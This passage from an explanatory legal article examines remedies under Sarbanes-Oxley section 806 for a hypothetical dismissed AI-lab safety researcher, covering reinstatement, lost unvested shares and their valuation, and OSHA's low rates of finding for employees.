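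Reinstatement is the hardest remedy to enforce. OSHA can order it before a hearing, but in 2006 a divided Second Circuit refused to enforce such an order. Many employees would rather not return to a manager who fired them, and a judge can award future lost pay when reinstatement is unworkable. But for a safety researcher, the old job may be the only way to keep working with the company's unreleased models.

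Misconduct that the company discovers after the dismissal can also reduce an award. In a 1995 age discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that back pay generally stops on the day the employer learns of something for which it would have fired the employee anyway. If Petrie's employer finds in September that she had downloaded the whole archive of cyberattack tests, it will probably make this argument.

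### Unvested shares

AI companies often pay engineers partly in shares that "vest", or become theirs, over several years. Engineers who quit or are dismissed normally lose any unvested shares, which can be most of what a dismissal costs them.

Suppose Petrie earns $300,000 a year and has a grant of 8,000 shares that vest in equal parts over four years. The company dismisses her after the first year, when a share is worth $150. Two months later she finds a job at the same salary but without shares. She has lost $50,000 in salary and 6,000 shares, which were worth $900,000 when she was dismissed. If the price has reached $400 by the time she wins, those shares are worth $2.4 million.

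Section 806 does not mention shares, but an award of $50,000 would plainly not make Petrie whole. Rulings on lost equity under the section seem scarce. In a useful precedent from age discrimination law, the Tenth Circuit in 2000 let a dismissed Safeway manager recover the gains he had lost on his stock options. The company may cite a clause in its share plan that makes unvested shares lapse when employment ends for any reason. Petrie can reply that no agreement may waive her rights under section 806, and that her employment ended only because the company broke the law.

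The share price to use is harder to settle. Valuing each batch of shares on the day it would have vested seems fairest, because the employee could first have sold them then, and interest makes up for the delay. She might argue for a later and higher price if she had always kept her shares. The company would respond by citing engineers who sold theirs as soon as they vested. It could also argue that she would have left before the last shares vested. Any shares from a new employer would reduce her loss.

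A stock market listing makes this easier, since anyone can look up the price on a given day. An employee who holds shares in the unlisted subsidiary they work for has more trouble, as would OpenAI's staff if *Gloss* turns out to cover them. Their best evidence is the price in a recent private sale or employee buyout.

If Petrie had also reported to the SEC before her dismissal, the Dodd-Frank Act would double her back pay. Her lawyer would then want the court to count the lost shares as back pay, which would add $900,000 to her award even at the lower price.

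### How many employees win

Richard Moberly, a law professor, published the first large study of section 806 claims in 2007. He examined more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the law's first three years. OSHA resolved 361 of the 491 complaints employees had filed and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6 percent. Administrative law judges decided 93 appeals and found for the employee in 6, or 6.5 percent.

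Moberly blamed the department for much of this. He found that OSHA and the judges decided most cases on legal grounds, reading each requirement of the statute strictly, and so seldom considered why the employee had lost her job.

The results did not improve. From 2002 to May 2011, OSHA upheld 21 complaints and dismissed 1,211, the Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported. Lawyers for employers had already explained the low success rate by saying that most complaints were weak (Center for Public Integrity, 2010). However, there is independent evidence of flaws in OSHA's investigations. The Labor Department's inspector general examined a year of whistleblower investigations under section 806 and two other laws and found that about 80 percent missed at least one of eight essential steps, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*.

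Those figures predate *Sylvester*, which relaxed the test for what a report must say. As of May 2026, OSHA's newest published counts for section 806 ended with September 2023. In the last year of those counts, the agency opened 106 section 806 cases and closed 114, some of them from earlier years. The table gives the outcomes OSHA recorded, with totals for the six years from October 2017.

| Outcome | Year to September 2023 | Six years to September 2023 |
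|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 2 | 9 |
| Settled | 17 | 156 |
| Dismissed | 73 | 466 |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 83 |
| Moved to federal court | 12 | 89 |
| Total | 114 | 803 |

OSHA found for the employee in about 1 percent of cases over the six years, but nearly one case in five ended in a settlement, which OSHA also counts as a positive outcome for the employee. A settlement may be worth two weeks' salary or two years', but the figures do not include the amounts.

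The counts also leave out complaints that OSHA turned away without opening a case. In the year to September 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints under the 25 whistleblower laws it enforces and opened 3,352 cases. Many of the rest were outside its authority. If section 806 complaints follow the same pattern, an employee's chance of getting anything from OSHA is well below one in five.

OSHA may soon stop handling these cases. Its budget request for 2027 proposes to move responsibility for section 806 and 23 other laws to a new Office of Civil Rights, so that OSHA can concentrate on retaliation over workplace safety.

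### Merit rates and deterrence

Section 806 works best when it deters retaliation, but OSHA cannot count the cases it deters. Suppose a manager wants to fire Petrie and asks the company's lawyers first. They ask when she sent her message, and he decides to keep her. Section 806 has protected her even though she never filed a complaint.

Effective deterrence could lower the merit rate. If companies did not retaliate when the evidence looked bad for them, the complaints that reached OSHA would mostly come from people whom the companies had good reason to dismiss. Settlements also lower the rate, because a company with a weak defense has the most reason to pay before OSHA decides. Other promising claims go to federal court. Murray's did, so OSHA's figures would not count it as a success even if his verdict had survived.

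The rate would also be this low if OSHA were rejecting good claims, and managers would then have little to fear. About a hundred cases a year is very few for all the listed companies in the United States. Retaliation may be rare, or employees may have heard how long Murray's case took and decided not to file.

Better evidence would come from comparing how often people who report fraud lose their jobs at covered companies and at similar private ones. Anthropic's listing allows a small version of this comparison. If employees agreed to answer questions, researchers could compare Anthropic's staff before and after November 18, 2026, and compare its staff with those of labs that are still private.
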